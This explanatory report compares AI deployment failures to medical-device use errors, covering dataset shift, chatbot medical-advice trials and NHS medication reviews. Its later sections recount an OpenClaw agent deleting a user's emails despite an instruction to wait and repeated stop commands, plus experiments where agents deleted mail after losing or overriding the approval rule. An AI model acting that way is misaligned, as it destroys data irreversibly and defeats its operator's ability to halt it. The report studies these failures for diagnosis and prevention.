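# Deployment-environment failures in AI systems: lessons from medical device use errors

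## Use errors, use environments and the device safety process

An AI system can pass all its developers' tests and still act against the wishes of the people who deployed it once it is in use, because the people, equipment and working conditions around it differ from those in the tests. This is a deployment-environment failure, and the difference that causes it is a use-environment mismatch.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort its shared mailbox. The agent did well in a trial where one attentive person checked each move it proposed. In the office, a receptionist approves its proposals forty at a time between phone calls, and an old filter in the mail program moves some messages before they reach the agent. A supplier's final demand ends up in the archive. Neither the model nor the mail has changed since the trial. If the mail had changed, the problem might be dataset shift, a difference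 between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use.

Medical device makers have dealt for decades with devices that work as designed but still hurt patients, as when a tired nurse in a noisy room misreads a pump's display. *Medical Device Use-Safety* (Kaye and Crowley, 2000), a guidance document for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), pointed to research suggesting that hazards from the way people use devices might be far more frequent and far more serious than hazards from devices that break. The discipline that deals with these hazards is called human factors engineering (mostly in the United States) or usability engineering (mostly elsewhere). It applies knowledge of what people can and cannot do to the design of the things they use. The most important texts here are IEC 62366-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and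 the FDA's guidance, which is not legally binding.

### Why "use error"

Device engineers write "use error" where most people would say "user error". The older phrase still appeared in 2000, in Kaye and Crowley's footnote on reportable deaths and injuries. Calling a mistake a user error blames the user before anyone has investigated. If the nurse is at fault, the obvious remedy is to retrain the nurse, but the next nurse may press the same wrong button. *Medical devices* (2020), the IEC's amendment to its standard, explains that use errors can often point to flaws in the interface design. That wording allows for mistakes that no redesign would have prevented, but the design is the part that a maker can change before the device ships.

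The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as a user's action, or failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected. The action or failure to act must also lead to a result that the user did not expect, that device failure alone did not cause, and that harmed someone or could have.

Kaye and Crowley describe a case that shows how the clauses work. A patient misunderstands the calibration procedure of a home-testing device, calibrates it wrongly, then uses it properly and acts on the number it shows. Calibrating wrongly is an action; skipping the calibration would have been an omission, and the definition covers both. The maker expected a calibration by the book and got something else. The patient expected a true reading and got a false one. No part of the device broke, though a broken part would not have ruled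 the case out unless it was the whole cause. And nobody needs to have come to harm. A false reading that happens to lead to no bad decision still counts, because it could have led to one. (The IEC has a separate name, "close call", for the case where a user almost makes the error and recovers in time.)

A use error is an action the maker did not expect, with a result the user did not expect. The definition does not mention competence or blame. "Expected" makes more sense here as "designed for" than as "predicted", since makers predict many wrong button presses that are still errors. A maker that never wrote down what it was designing for therefore has no basis for calling anything an error, which is one good reason for the device process to start with a written description of the users and the places where they will use the device.

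The user's expectation matters just as much in deciding what counts as a use error. Sabotaging a device is not a use error, however much harm it does, because the saboteur gets the result they expected.

### Users, environments and interfaces

The FDA treats a device in use as a system made up of the users, the environments in which they use the device, and the user interface. The user reads the device, interprets the reading, decides what to do and acts. The device responds and shows the result, and the cycle repeats. Safe use depends on how the three parts of the system interact, so an engineer who inspects only the device can miss the problem.

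Besides doctors and nurses, the FDA counts as users the people who install, clean and repair a device, patients who treat themselves, and parents who treat their children. These users differ in eyesight, memory, training and patience. Kaye and Crowley describe blood glucose meters with very small displays. Diabetics often have damaged retinas, so many of the people who needed the meters had trouble reading them. Later models had larger displays.

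The interface covers whatever the user sees, hears or touches, along with the packaging, labels, training and the logic that determines how the device responds. For the mailbox agent, it would include the approval screen, the wording of each proposal and the rules for when the agent stops to ask.

For the use environment, the FDA's *Human Factors Considerations* lists dim or glaring light, noise that drowns out alarms, rooms with several models of the same device, clutter, distraction, and moving vehicles that shake both the device and its user. The IEC's 2020 amendment added social conditions, such as whether people work in a team or alone, whether the place is calm or chaotic, how much stress they are under and how long the shift lasts. Kaye and Crowley used "mental workload" for the amount of thinking and concentration a person puts into using a device, and observed that the surroundings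 can push it past what the person can manage. Their example is an operating room with so many alarms on different devices that the anaesthetist cannot tell which one is sounding. Each alarm may have passed its own test, since the problem arises only when the devices are in the same room.

The list needs to be extended for AI systems, because much of an agent's environment is other software. In this report, "use environment" therefore means the physical, technical and organisational conditions in which people use a system, including other programs, interruptions and workload.

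### Six situations that produce hazards

The FDA ties use-related hazards to one or more of six situations:

- Using the device takes physical, perceptual or cognitive abilities that the user does not have.
- The device works differently from what the user expects or finds intuitive.
- The environment affects how the device operates, and the user does not recognise or understand the effect.
- The environment weakens the user's own ability to see, hear, think or handle the device.
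- People use the device in a way that the maker could have anticipated but did not consider.
- People use the device in an inappropriate way that the maker did anticipate and could have guarded against, but did not.

The environment is the direct cause in the third and fourth. It can act on the device without the user realising, as when the old mail filter changes what the agent sees, or it can act on the user, as when the ringing phone distracts the receptionist. Removing the filter would address the first problem, but helping the receptionist read more carefully would take a different fix, such as reducing interruptions.

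A small display or a knob that turns the wrong way can cause problems even in a quiet room. When a device is used in a way its maker didn't consider, the environment is sometimes the unconsidered part, as when a device designed for hospitals is used in a living room.

### Normal and abnormal use

The IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the consolidated text of the standard, defines normal use as including both correct use and use error, so a maker cannot dismiss a wrong button press as outside its concern. Abnormal use is a conscious, deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and that the maker has no further reasonable means of controlling through the interface. The IEC's examples are recklessness, sabotage and deliberate disregard of safety information. A maker can use the standard's process to identify the risks of abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce them.

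The condition about "further reasonable means" is important, but not everyone is happy with it. Johner Institute, a medical device regulation consultancy, calls the reason for its inclusion a secret of the standards committees. The institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables the safety alarms on a respirator because they are distracting.

The technician's act in that example was deliberate, but it may not be abnormal use. If the alarms went off all day for no reason, then better alarms were a reasonable means of control that the maker had not used, and the act does not meet the definition. It seems much closer to the FDA's case of a bad habit that the maker anticipated and could have guarded against. Whether a use is abnormal therefore depends partly on how good the design was, and a maker cannot settle the question by citing the user's intent. Likewise, when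 the receptionist approves forty proposals without reading them, this is not abnormal use if a better approval screen could reasonably have prevented it.

ISO 14971, the general standard for managing medical device risks, covers some of what the usability standard leaves out. It applies to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", whether deliberate or not. Johner Institute gives the example of a patient who shares a blood-sampling lancet with relatives, although the instructions say to use it only once.

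### The nine steps of IEC 62366-1

The IEC's process asks the following of a maker:

1. Write the use specification, which describes the intended users, uses and use environments.
2. Identify the features of the interface that bear on safety, and the use errors that could occur with them.
3. Identify the known or foreseeable hazards (sources of harm) and hazardous situations (circumstances that expose people to them).
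4. Describe the hazard-related use scenarios, the sequences of tasks in which a use error could lead to harm.
5. Select the scenarios that the summative evaluation will cover.
6. Write the specification of the user interface.
7. Plan the evaluations.
8. Design and build the interface, with formative evaluation along the way to find its weaknesses.
9. Carry out the summative evaluation, a test of the finished interface with representative users.

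The 2020 amendment explicitly allows the maker to repeat these steps. In step 5, the maker can select every scenario or a subset, and any subset has to reflect the severity of the possible harm. The criterion is severity rather than likelihood because the IEC knows of no validated technique for predicting how likely a person is to commit a use error. The FDA agrees and adds that many use errors are only discovered when someone simulates the use and observes it.

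A manufacturer that has followed the process may presume that its device's usability is acceptable for safety until there is objective evidence to the contrary. The IEC notes that such evidence can come from surveillance after release.

The IEC published the first edition, *Medical devices* (2007), as IEC 62366. In February 2015 it replaced this with IEC 62366-1, *Medical devices* (2015), which has a more streamlined process and closer links to ISO 14971. The 2020 amendment addressed 22 issues that experts had raised but did not fundamentally change the process.

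On 29 May 2026 the FDA issued final guidance on what human factors information makers should include when they apply to market a device. The first draft dates from February 2016, according to the Federal Register (2026). FDA staff explained the guidance at a town hall in July, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The guidance sorts applications into three categories by how much information they should include, from a short summary to a full report with test results. In one of the staff's examples, software that detects gastrointestinal lesions gets an improved detection algorithm. Since the users, the interface and the place of use stay the same, the maker needs to supply only a brief justification and summary. That rule is sensible for a lesion detector but would be risky for an agent, because a change in the model can change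 what users have to check and approve even if the interface stays the same.

On 3 August 2026 the FDA followed with a revision of its older guidance, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026). It was the first in ten years, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, found the framework intact. The FDA added definitions of normal use and use environment, aligned its wording on abnormal use with the IEC's, and deleted a report outline that the May document had made redundant. Manufacturers now use the August document to guide the engineering and the May document to decide what to submit to the FDA.

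### Who the operator is

In a hospital, the operator is the person who handles the device; the FDA writes of components that the operator "connects, positions, configures or manipulates". In AI products, the operator is usually a business that builds a service on a model and writes the model's standing instructions, while the user is whoever types into the service. In writing on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, the operator is the person whose wishes the system should be trying to carry out. A device engineer would call a nurse who dictates notes to an AI scribe an operator, but the company that sells the scribe would call the nurse a user.

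From here on, the operator is the person or organisation whose instructions a deployed system is meant to carry out. A user is anyone who interacts with the system, whether or not they are also the operator. In the 2007 edition of its device standard, the IEC similarly distinguished the "responsible organization" from the user and allowed that either could be the source of abnormal use. In the mailbox case, the company is the operator and the receptionist is a user. The receptionist's click on "approve" is therefore weak evidence of what the company wanted, and the company would not have chosen to archive a final demand.

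## Telling a use-environment failure from dataset shift and from a model fault

When the company finds the final demand in its archive, the cause could lie in the mail, the model or the office. Suppliers may have changed how they word their demands since the trial. The model may always have been bad at recognising final demands, which nobody noticed because the trial included none. Or the mail and the model may be fine, and the cause may be the old filter, the approval screen and the ringing phone. The company needs to know which, because retraining the model won't help if the receptionist has no time to read.

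### Dataset shift and its kinds

Write x for the input a model receives and y for the correct answer. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each pair of input and answer turns up. Dataset shift is a difference between this distribution in the data that developers used to train or test the model and the same distribution in use:

P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The joint distribution of the input x and the answer y factors as P(x) · P(y | x) or as P(y) · P(x | y), where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. The main kinds of dataset shift differ in which factor changes.

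In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose developers train a model to predict hip fractures from age, weight and bone density, using data on people in their fifties, and a nursing home then uses it for residents in their late eighties. The link between these measurements and fractures hasn't changed, but the training data included hardly anyone like these residents, so the model has to extrapolate.

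In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. Flu looks much the same in July as in January, but far fewer people with a cough have it. A model might flag 90% of flu patients and wrongly flag 10% of the others. If 30% of patients have flu, then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, of the flagged patients have it. If only 3% have flu, the share falls to 0.027 / (0.027 + 0.097), or about 22%. Most of the model's flags are then false, even though it distinguishes flu from other coughs as well as before.

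In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a new right answer. In 2017, American cardiology societies lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. A reading of 135/85 now counts as high, but a model trained on older records would still apply the old threshold.

Real cases are seldom this easy to classify. Epic, which sells health record software to hospitals, offers a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher risk score than a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, but in real-world use it was 0.63. In the weeks after the first COVID-19 admissions, the number of sepsis alerts more than doubled because the model did not reliably distinguish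 the new disease from bacterial sepsis.

The alerts are the better evidence of dataset shift. COVID brought in many more patients with fever and fast breathing, which changed P(x), and those signs indicated bacterial sepsis less often than before, which changed P(y | x). The low AUC is harder to interpret. Label shift alone can't explain it, because AUC compares patients who develop sepsis with patients who don't, regardless of how many there are of each. Covariate or concept shift could explain it, but a hospital could also measure a lower AUC on the same patients only because it defined sepsis differently from Epic.

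### The chain from situation to action

A model's test score covers one step of a longer process. Between something happening in the world and somebody acting on a model's advice, there is a chain:

situation → what the user enters → what reaches the model → the model's output → what the user sees → what the user does

When a patient uses a chatbot, the situation is the illness. The patient types in some of the symptoms. The software adds the company's standing instructions, perhaps shortens a long conversation, and passes the result to the model. (Shortening can drop an instruction, as the user reported had happened in the mailbox deletion of February 2026, covered in the next section.) The model produces an answer, the app displays it, and the patient stays at home or calls an ambulance. In a long conversation this chain repeats many times, because the patient reads each answer before typing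 the next message.

If s, e, x, o, v and a stand for the six stages in order, the probability of a given action in a given situation is

P(a | s) = Σ P(e | s) · P(x | e) · P(o | x) · P(v | o) · P(a | v, s)

where the sum runs over everything the user might enter, everything the model might receive, and so on. The last factor includes s because users know their own situation and may overrule what is on the screen.

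Only P(o | x) describes the model. A model fault is a wrong output for an input that is complete and of a kind the developers meant the model to handle. Pure dataset shift changes how often each situation occurs, or what the right answer to it is, but leaves every factor in the formula the same. Use-environment mismatch changes the factors on either side of P(o | x) but not the model itself.

The two overlap at the links before the model. The data that a model meets depend both on the cases and on how people and software turn a case into an input:

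P(x, y) = Σ P(s, y) · P(x | s)

A change in P(x | s) therefore shifts the data even if the patients are the same, as happened in Thai clinics where poor lighting spoiled photographs of the eye. A statistician would call this covariate shift, and a device engineer would call it a problem with the room. Both descriptions are right, so the choice of fix depends on whether it is easier to retrain the model on bad photographs or to improve the lighting.

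The links after the model, P(v | o) and P(a | v, s), do not appear in the equation for P(x, y). So even careful monitoring of the model's inputs for dataset shift will not detect a screen that cuts off the end of a warning, or a receptionist who approves forty proposals at a time.

### Three substitution tests

An investigator can find the link that failed by swapping part of the chain for something else and checking whether the result changes.

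In the direct test, investigators give the model the original case, complete and in plain terms, with no user in between. In the replay test, they take the exact input the model received in the field from the logs and run it in the developers' test setting. In the interface test, they keep the same users and model but change what lies between them, such as the form, the screen or the approval step.

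| Test | Result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Right answer | The links around the model |
| Direct | Wrong answer, though the model does well on its original test cases | Dataset shift |
| Direct | Wrong answer, and the model also fails similar cases from the original tests | Model fault |
| Replay (after a right answer in the direct test) | Same wrong output as in the field | What the user entered, or what the software did to it |
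| Replay | Right output, though the output in the field was wrong | The deployment configuration: instructions, tools, memory, model version |
| Replay | Right output, as in the field | The display, or what the user did next |
| Interface | Users do better | The old interface |
| Interface | Users do no better | Workload, skills or surroundings, or a flaw that both interfaces share |

In the mailbox case, the company would start by giving the agent the final demand as the supplier wrote it. If the agent marks it as urgent, the company would then check the log. If the demand isn't in the log, the old filter moved it before the agent could see it, and there is nothing to replay. If the log shows that the agent received only the subject line, and replaying that line produces "archive" again, the company would check the mail program next. If the agent received the whole message and marked it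 as urgent, the demand was lost at a later step, and the company could try showing the receptionist ten proposals at a time, with the urgent ones on top.

A replay needs a record of everything that reached the model, which is often more than what the user typed. It also needs repetition, because most language models give varying answers to the same input, so a single correct replay proves very little. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, ran an AI system ten times on each patient's record and got highly consistent results for only 14.2% of the patients. When the first run raised no concern about a patient, a later run matched it only 62.9% of the time.

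Conversations are even harder to replay because the user's second message is a reply to the model's first answer. If the model answers differently in the replay, the rest of the log no longer fits, so only the opening message can be replayed without this problem.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on a large field log of 202,590 conversations that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan exported from their ChatGPT accounts. These exports contain what people wrote and what ChatGPT answered, but not a doctor's diagnosis. An investigator could replay the messages but would not have the full case needed for a direct test.

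*Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) describes a method related to the replay test. The method takes a mistake from a medical conversation, builds a new scenario around it and tests two models on that scenario. If both get it right, another prompt makes the scenario harder and the models try again. This is a good way to collect hard questions for other models but a poor way to diagnose a failure in the field, because the scenario changes until a model gets it wrong.

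More fundamentally, a substitution can show that changing one link was enough to change the result, but changing another link might have worked just as well. Investigators who forget this will tend to blame whichever link they tested first.

### People using chatbots for medical advice

The best worked case so far is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) The trial gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each to act out. In one, a student gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the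 scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each group gave 600 responses.

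The researchers also ran what amounts to a direct test by giving the models the full scenarios. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models.

The models alone chose the right action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the chatbot users. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how serious their condition was.

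The direct test therefore gives different results for the two tasks. The models did very well alone at naming conditions, so nearly all of the failure there came from the links around them. But they chose the wrong action in more than four cases out of ten, even when given the whole scenario. Llama 3 alone scored 48.8%, which was not statistically significantly different from the score of the people who used it. In the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, said that AI "has the medical knowledge" but that people struggle to get useful advice from it. That is a fair summary of the results for naming conditions, but it overstates how well the models chose an action, which is the task that determines whether anybody calls an ambulance.

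Instead of running a replay test, Bean and colleagues counted how often a relevant condition came up anywhere in the conversation, which is nearly as useful. One came up in 65.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+. The average is about 69%, so roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model's answer and at least another 34 between the answer and the user's decision.

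The transcripts help explain the first loss. The researchers read 30 of them closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's opening message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions. This is understandable, since someone who could reliably tell good suggestions from bad would probably not have needed the chatbot.

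The models made mistakes of their own in conversation. In one exchange, a model recommended both a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. In two others, a model gave the right answer first, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details.

In the most alarming case, two users with the headache scenario, which describes bleeding around the brain, sent GPT-4o very similar messages. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* lists widely different answers to slightly different questions among the study's main findings. But only the user told to seek emergency care had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main signs doctors look for. The error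 could have been avoided if the other user had mentioned the sudden onset or if GPT-4o had asked about it.

The result is arguably a model fault rather than a use-environment failure. Doctors ask questions because they don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter. If asking is part of the model's job, a model that doesn't ask is faulty, and the direct test can't reveal the fault because it supplies all the answers in advance. But whether this is a fault depends on what the developers set out to build. A model built to answer exam questions isn't faulty because it doesn't interview patients. In that case, the failure comes from testing the model on complete cases and using it on incomplete ones, though the best repair may still be to change the model.

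### Why simulated users were a poor substitute

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, and developers would much rather have one model play the patient while another gives the advice. Bean and colleagues also tried this, running 300 conversations in which GPT-4o acted as a patient with no medical knowledge.

The simulated patients did much better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the right action in 57.3%. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action in all ten attempts or in none. A scenario's score with simulated patients had no relationship to its score with real people for naming conditions, and only a weak one for choosing the right action.

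A simulated user replaces two links in the chain, P(e | s) and P(a | v, s), with a language model's version of them. The real failures occurred at those links, so a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected about 61% and got less than 35%.

Exam scores were no better a guide to how well people did with the models. The researchers selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios from MedQA, a standard question set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%.

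The trial also differs from real life, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge. Participants acted out a story at a computer, without the illness, pain or fear of a real emergency. It is unclear whether fear would make them describe their symptoms better or worse.

### Newer models and other interfaces

All three models date from 2024, and participants used them between August and October that year. Models have improved enormously since then, so 34.5% can't be taken as the figure for today's chatbots. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether people using them would also do better. Finding out would require the same kind of trial with current models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* is a registered trial, listed as completed, that compares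 lay people using an LLM with those using an ordinary search engine. Its results would be a useful check on the British ones.

Further studies have tested newer models without human participants. In early 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues reported, also in *Nature Medicine*, that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) suspected in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test had caused this result. The test made the model answer with a letter from A to D, rely only on the information in the message, and choose an answer even when it would normally have asked a question.

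Five models each assessed an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats, with the same clinical content. When the models had to pick a letter, GPT-5.2 was right 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The other two models, both Claude models, were right every time in both formats.

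This is effectively an interface test, with the researchers as the users. It also shows a weakness in the direct test, which has its own interface. An investigator who gives a model the full case on an exam form and gets a wrong answer may attribute the error to the model when the form caused it.

The asthma result is striking, but across all 17 of their scenarios, everyday messages without the exam rules raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. Language models wrote the scenarios and graded the free-text answers. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the exact prompts from the original study, removing the exam rules helped some models and hurt others. The format clearly matters, but a more natural one doesn't always give better results. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) covers even newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and shows that how safe a model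 appears depends on who grades it.

The nearest thing to an interface test with real users is a comparison by employees of Infermedica, which makes symptom checkers. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed 116,890 completed sessions on the company's public website. Visitors could fill in a questionnaire or chat with an LLM, and the same medical reasoning engine generated the advice in both cases.

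The chat collected a median of 36 medical details, against 32 for the questionnaire. The biggest difference was in reports of a recent stressful situation, which came up in 13.3% of chats and 1% of questionnaires. This is likely because the chat included an open question about recent changes in the person's life and the questionnaire did not, so the engine received different information.

It is much harder to say whether the chat led to better decisions. Among people the system advised to go to an emergency room, 23.7% of chat users and 10.5% of questionnaire users said they intended to go. But visitors chose their own interface, and 54% of those who started a chat finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. The follow-up survey reached 31.2% of chat users and 5.9% of questionnaire users. People who finish a longer chat and then fill in a survey are probably more inclined to take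 advice anyway. Testing the effect of the interface would have required assigning it at random.

### Medication reviews with no user in the way

The NHS study by Normand and colleagues, published in December 2025, makes a good contrast because it tested a model directly on field data, with no user relaying the case. The researchers gave patients' records from general practices in Cheshire and Merseyside to gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI had released that August, and asked it to find problems with the patients' medicines. An experienced clinician then graded the output for 277 patients.

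The system flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who didn't. It was much worse at working out what the problem was and what to do about it, and its output was entirely correct for only 46.9% of patients.

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures and sorted them by cause. Only 25 were factual errors. The system gave three different wrong answers about what was in Monomil XL, a heart medicine. The other 153 were failures of what the researchers call contextual reasoning. In 51 the system was too confident when the facts were uncertain, and in 49 it applied a guideline without adjusting it to the patient. In 30 it misunderstood how British healthcare works, and in 23 it had the right goal but pursued it unsafely, such as by stopping a drug at once when the patient needed to come off it gradually.

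So missing medical knowledge was a small part of the problem. But the individual cases don't support the conclusion that the model lacked context and that most of these were use-environment failures.

One patient was an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty, who had stopped taking several heart medicines nine months earlier. The system recommended restarting all of them. The model gave her frailty too little weight even though it was in the record, which is a model fault. But the records contained only coded entries and none of the doctors' written notes. If she had told her doctor that she wanted comfort more than a longer life, the model's input would not have included it. That part of the failure belongs to the link between the situation and the input.

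In another case the system treated two prescriptions for ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as an accidental duplicate. The doctor had prescribed a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet on purpose, because no single tablet contains 3.75 mg. The record was complete, but the model lacked practical knowledge that, according to Normand and colleagues, rarely appears in the sources available for training.

A third patient was taking methotrexate together with a painkiller that interacts with it. The system recommended withholding the methotrexate, which could have brought back a serious illness. It should have suggested asking the specialist. Normand and colleagues think such systems need a way to request more information. This one had to base its recommendations on whatever was in the record, so part of the overconfidence may come from the deployment configuration.

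A variant of the direct test could separate these causes. An investigator would add the missing fact to the record by hand, for instance that the patient wants comfort above all, and run the system again several times. The record was at fault if the bad recommendation disappears, and the model was if it persists. Normand and colleagues derived their categories by reading the failures, so their ratio of about six contextual failures to one factual error is not a ratio of environment failures to model faults.

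The total is probably too low as well. A single clinician did the grading with the system's output visible, which makes it easy to accept a plausible suggestion. The clinician agreed with the system on whether there was a problem in 95.7% of cases, but Normand and colleagues estimated that agreement should have been at most 87.8%, given how often the system contradicted itself on repeated runs.

A stronger model would probably identify what is in Monomil XL and might well give more weight to an old woman's frailty, but it still could not use a doctor's note that nobody had sent it.

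## Is a use-environment failure an alignment failure?

An instruction can be missing from a model's input, as the doctors' notes were in the NHS study. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, believes this is why her AI agent deleted hundreds of her emails in February 2026, after she had told it to do nothing without her approval. As in the office example, the agent did well in a trial and then acted against its operator's wishes in a bigger mailbox. Whether this was misalignment depends on how the word is defined, and people who work on AI define it differently.

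### The mailbox deletion of February 2026

Yue ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. The same routine had worked for weeks on what she called her toy inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, the agent was archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what it would archive or delete. Her message ended "don't action until I tell you to".

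The agent started deleting emails. Willison (2026) described the exchange on his weblog, where he reposted Yue's account and screenshot. One of the agent's commands included the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" and exempted a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked from her phone what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands. She then ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent had deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it had deleted hundreds of emails.

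Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's history outgrows the window, the software around the model replaces the history with a shorter version, usually a summary. As *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out, whatever the shorter version leaves out no longer reaches the model in later steps. The toy inbox was small enough to avoid compaction, but the real one triggered it, and by Yue's account the instruction to wait was lost.

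Yue's explanation is plausible, but she wasn't sure of it. When someone suggested that the agent had other standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had removed all the ones she could find but might have missed something. Compaction also doesn't explain why her stop messages failed, since she sent them after the agent had begun deleting. It is unclear whether the model read them between commands or they waited in a queue until it was too late.

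In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation with a mailbox of 460 emails. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, the model from the NHS study, to go through the inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user approved. A script played the user and never approved a deletion. At about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the software compacted the history into a summary and the script told the agent to keep going. The agent never deleted mail before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait for approval.

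The agent deleted mail in 2 of the 25 sessions where the rule survived and in 28 of the 75 where it didn't. This pattern is clear, although the 100 sessions continued from only 20 summaries and so are less informative than 100 independent trials.

Restating the rule right after compaction helped, but the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. A lost instruction can't explain these failures. In one, the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while already calling the delete command.

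### Was it only a larger inbox?

A sceptic could call the failure dataset shift, because the real inbox was much larger than the toy one and input length is as much a property of the data as wording is. The remedy would then be to test the agent on larger inboxes.

If Yue is right, the bigger inbox triggered the failure, but length alone doesn't explain it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) separated the effect of a long conversation from the effect of losing a rule, using a model called GLM-5.1 and rules such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. The model never broke the rule when it was visible in a long, uncompacted conversation, but broke it 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the violations stopped. The long conversation had only 5,900 tokens, far fewer than a real inbox, but the agent in Wang and colleagues'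 experiment also followed its rule up to 100,000 tokens, until the software compacted the history.

In the previous section's notation, a bigger inbox changes the situation s, and compaction changes P(x | s), which describes what reaches the model. The direct and replay tests could separate these two effects. If the agent waits for approval when given the whole inbox and the instruction, but deletes mail when given only the logged summary, the summary is the problem.

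A better objection is that the model itself wrote the summary. Most agents use the same model to write the summary and to act on it, so a model that drops the rule has arguably done part of its own job badly. Chen tested this by having some models continue from summaries that other models had written. The quality of the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Each figure rests on 15 trials, but the difference is large.

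The model and its surroundings can't be cleanly separated here. The model writes the summary, but the agent's developer decides when to compact, what the summary should contain and whether to keep the user's instruction separately. A developer could fix the problem by changing either the model or the software around it.

Testing on bigger inboxes would also reveal little if the tests only measured finished work. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 269 instructions people gave coding agents in 44 real sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. The difference makes sense because an agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but the files rarely record what it was supposed to leave alone. In separate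 benchmark runs, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed with how early the software summarized their history, so an agent can score well and still lose the instruction its operator cares about most.

### Three positions on alignment

The narrowest of the three positions comes from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives rather than its knowledge or ability. If the AI buys apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges, the AI is mistaken but still aligned. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment".

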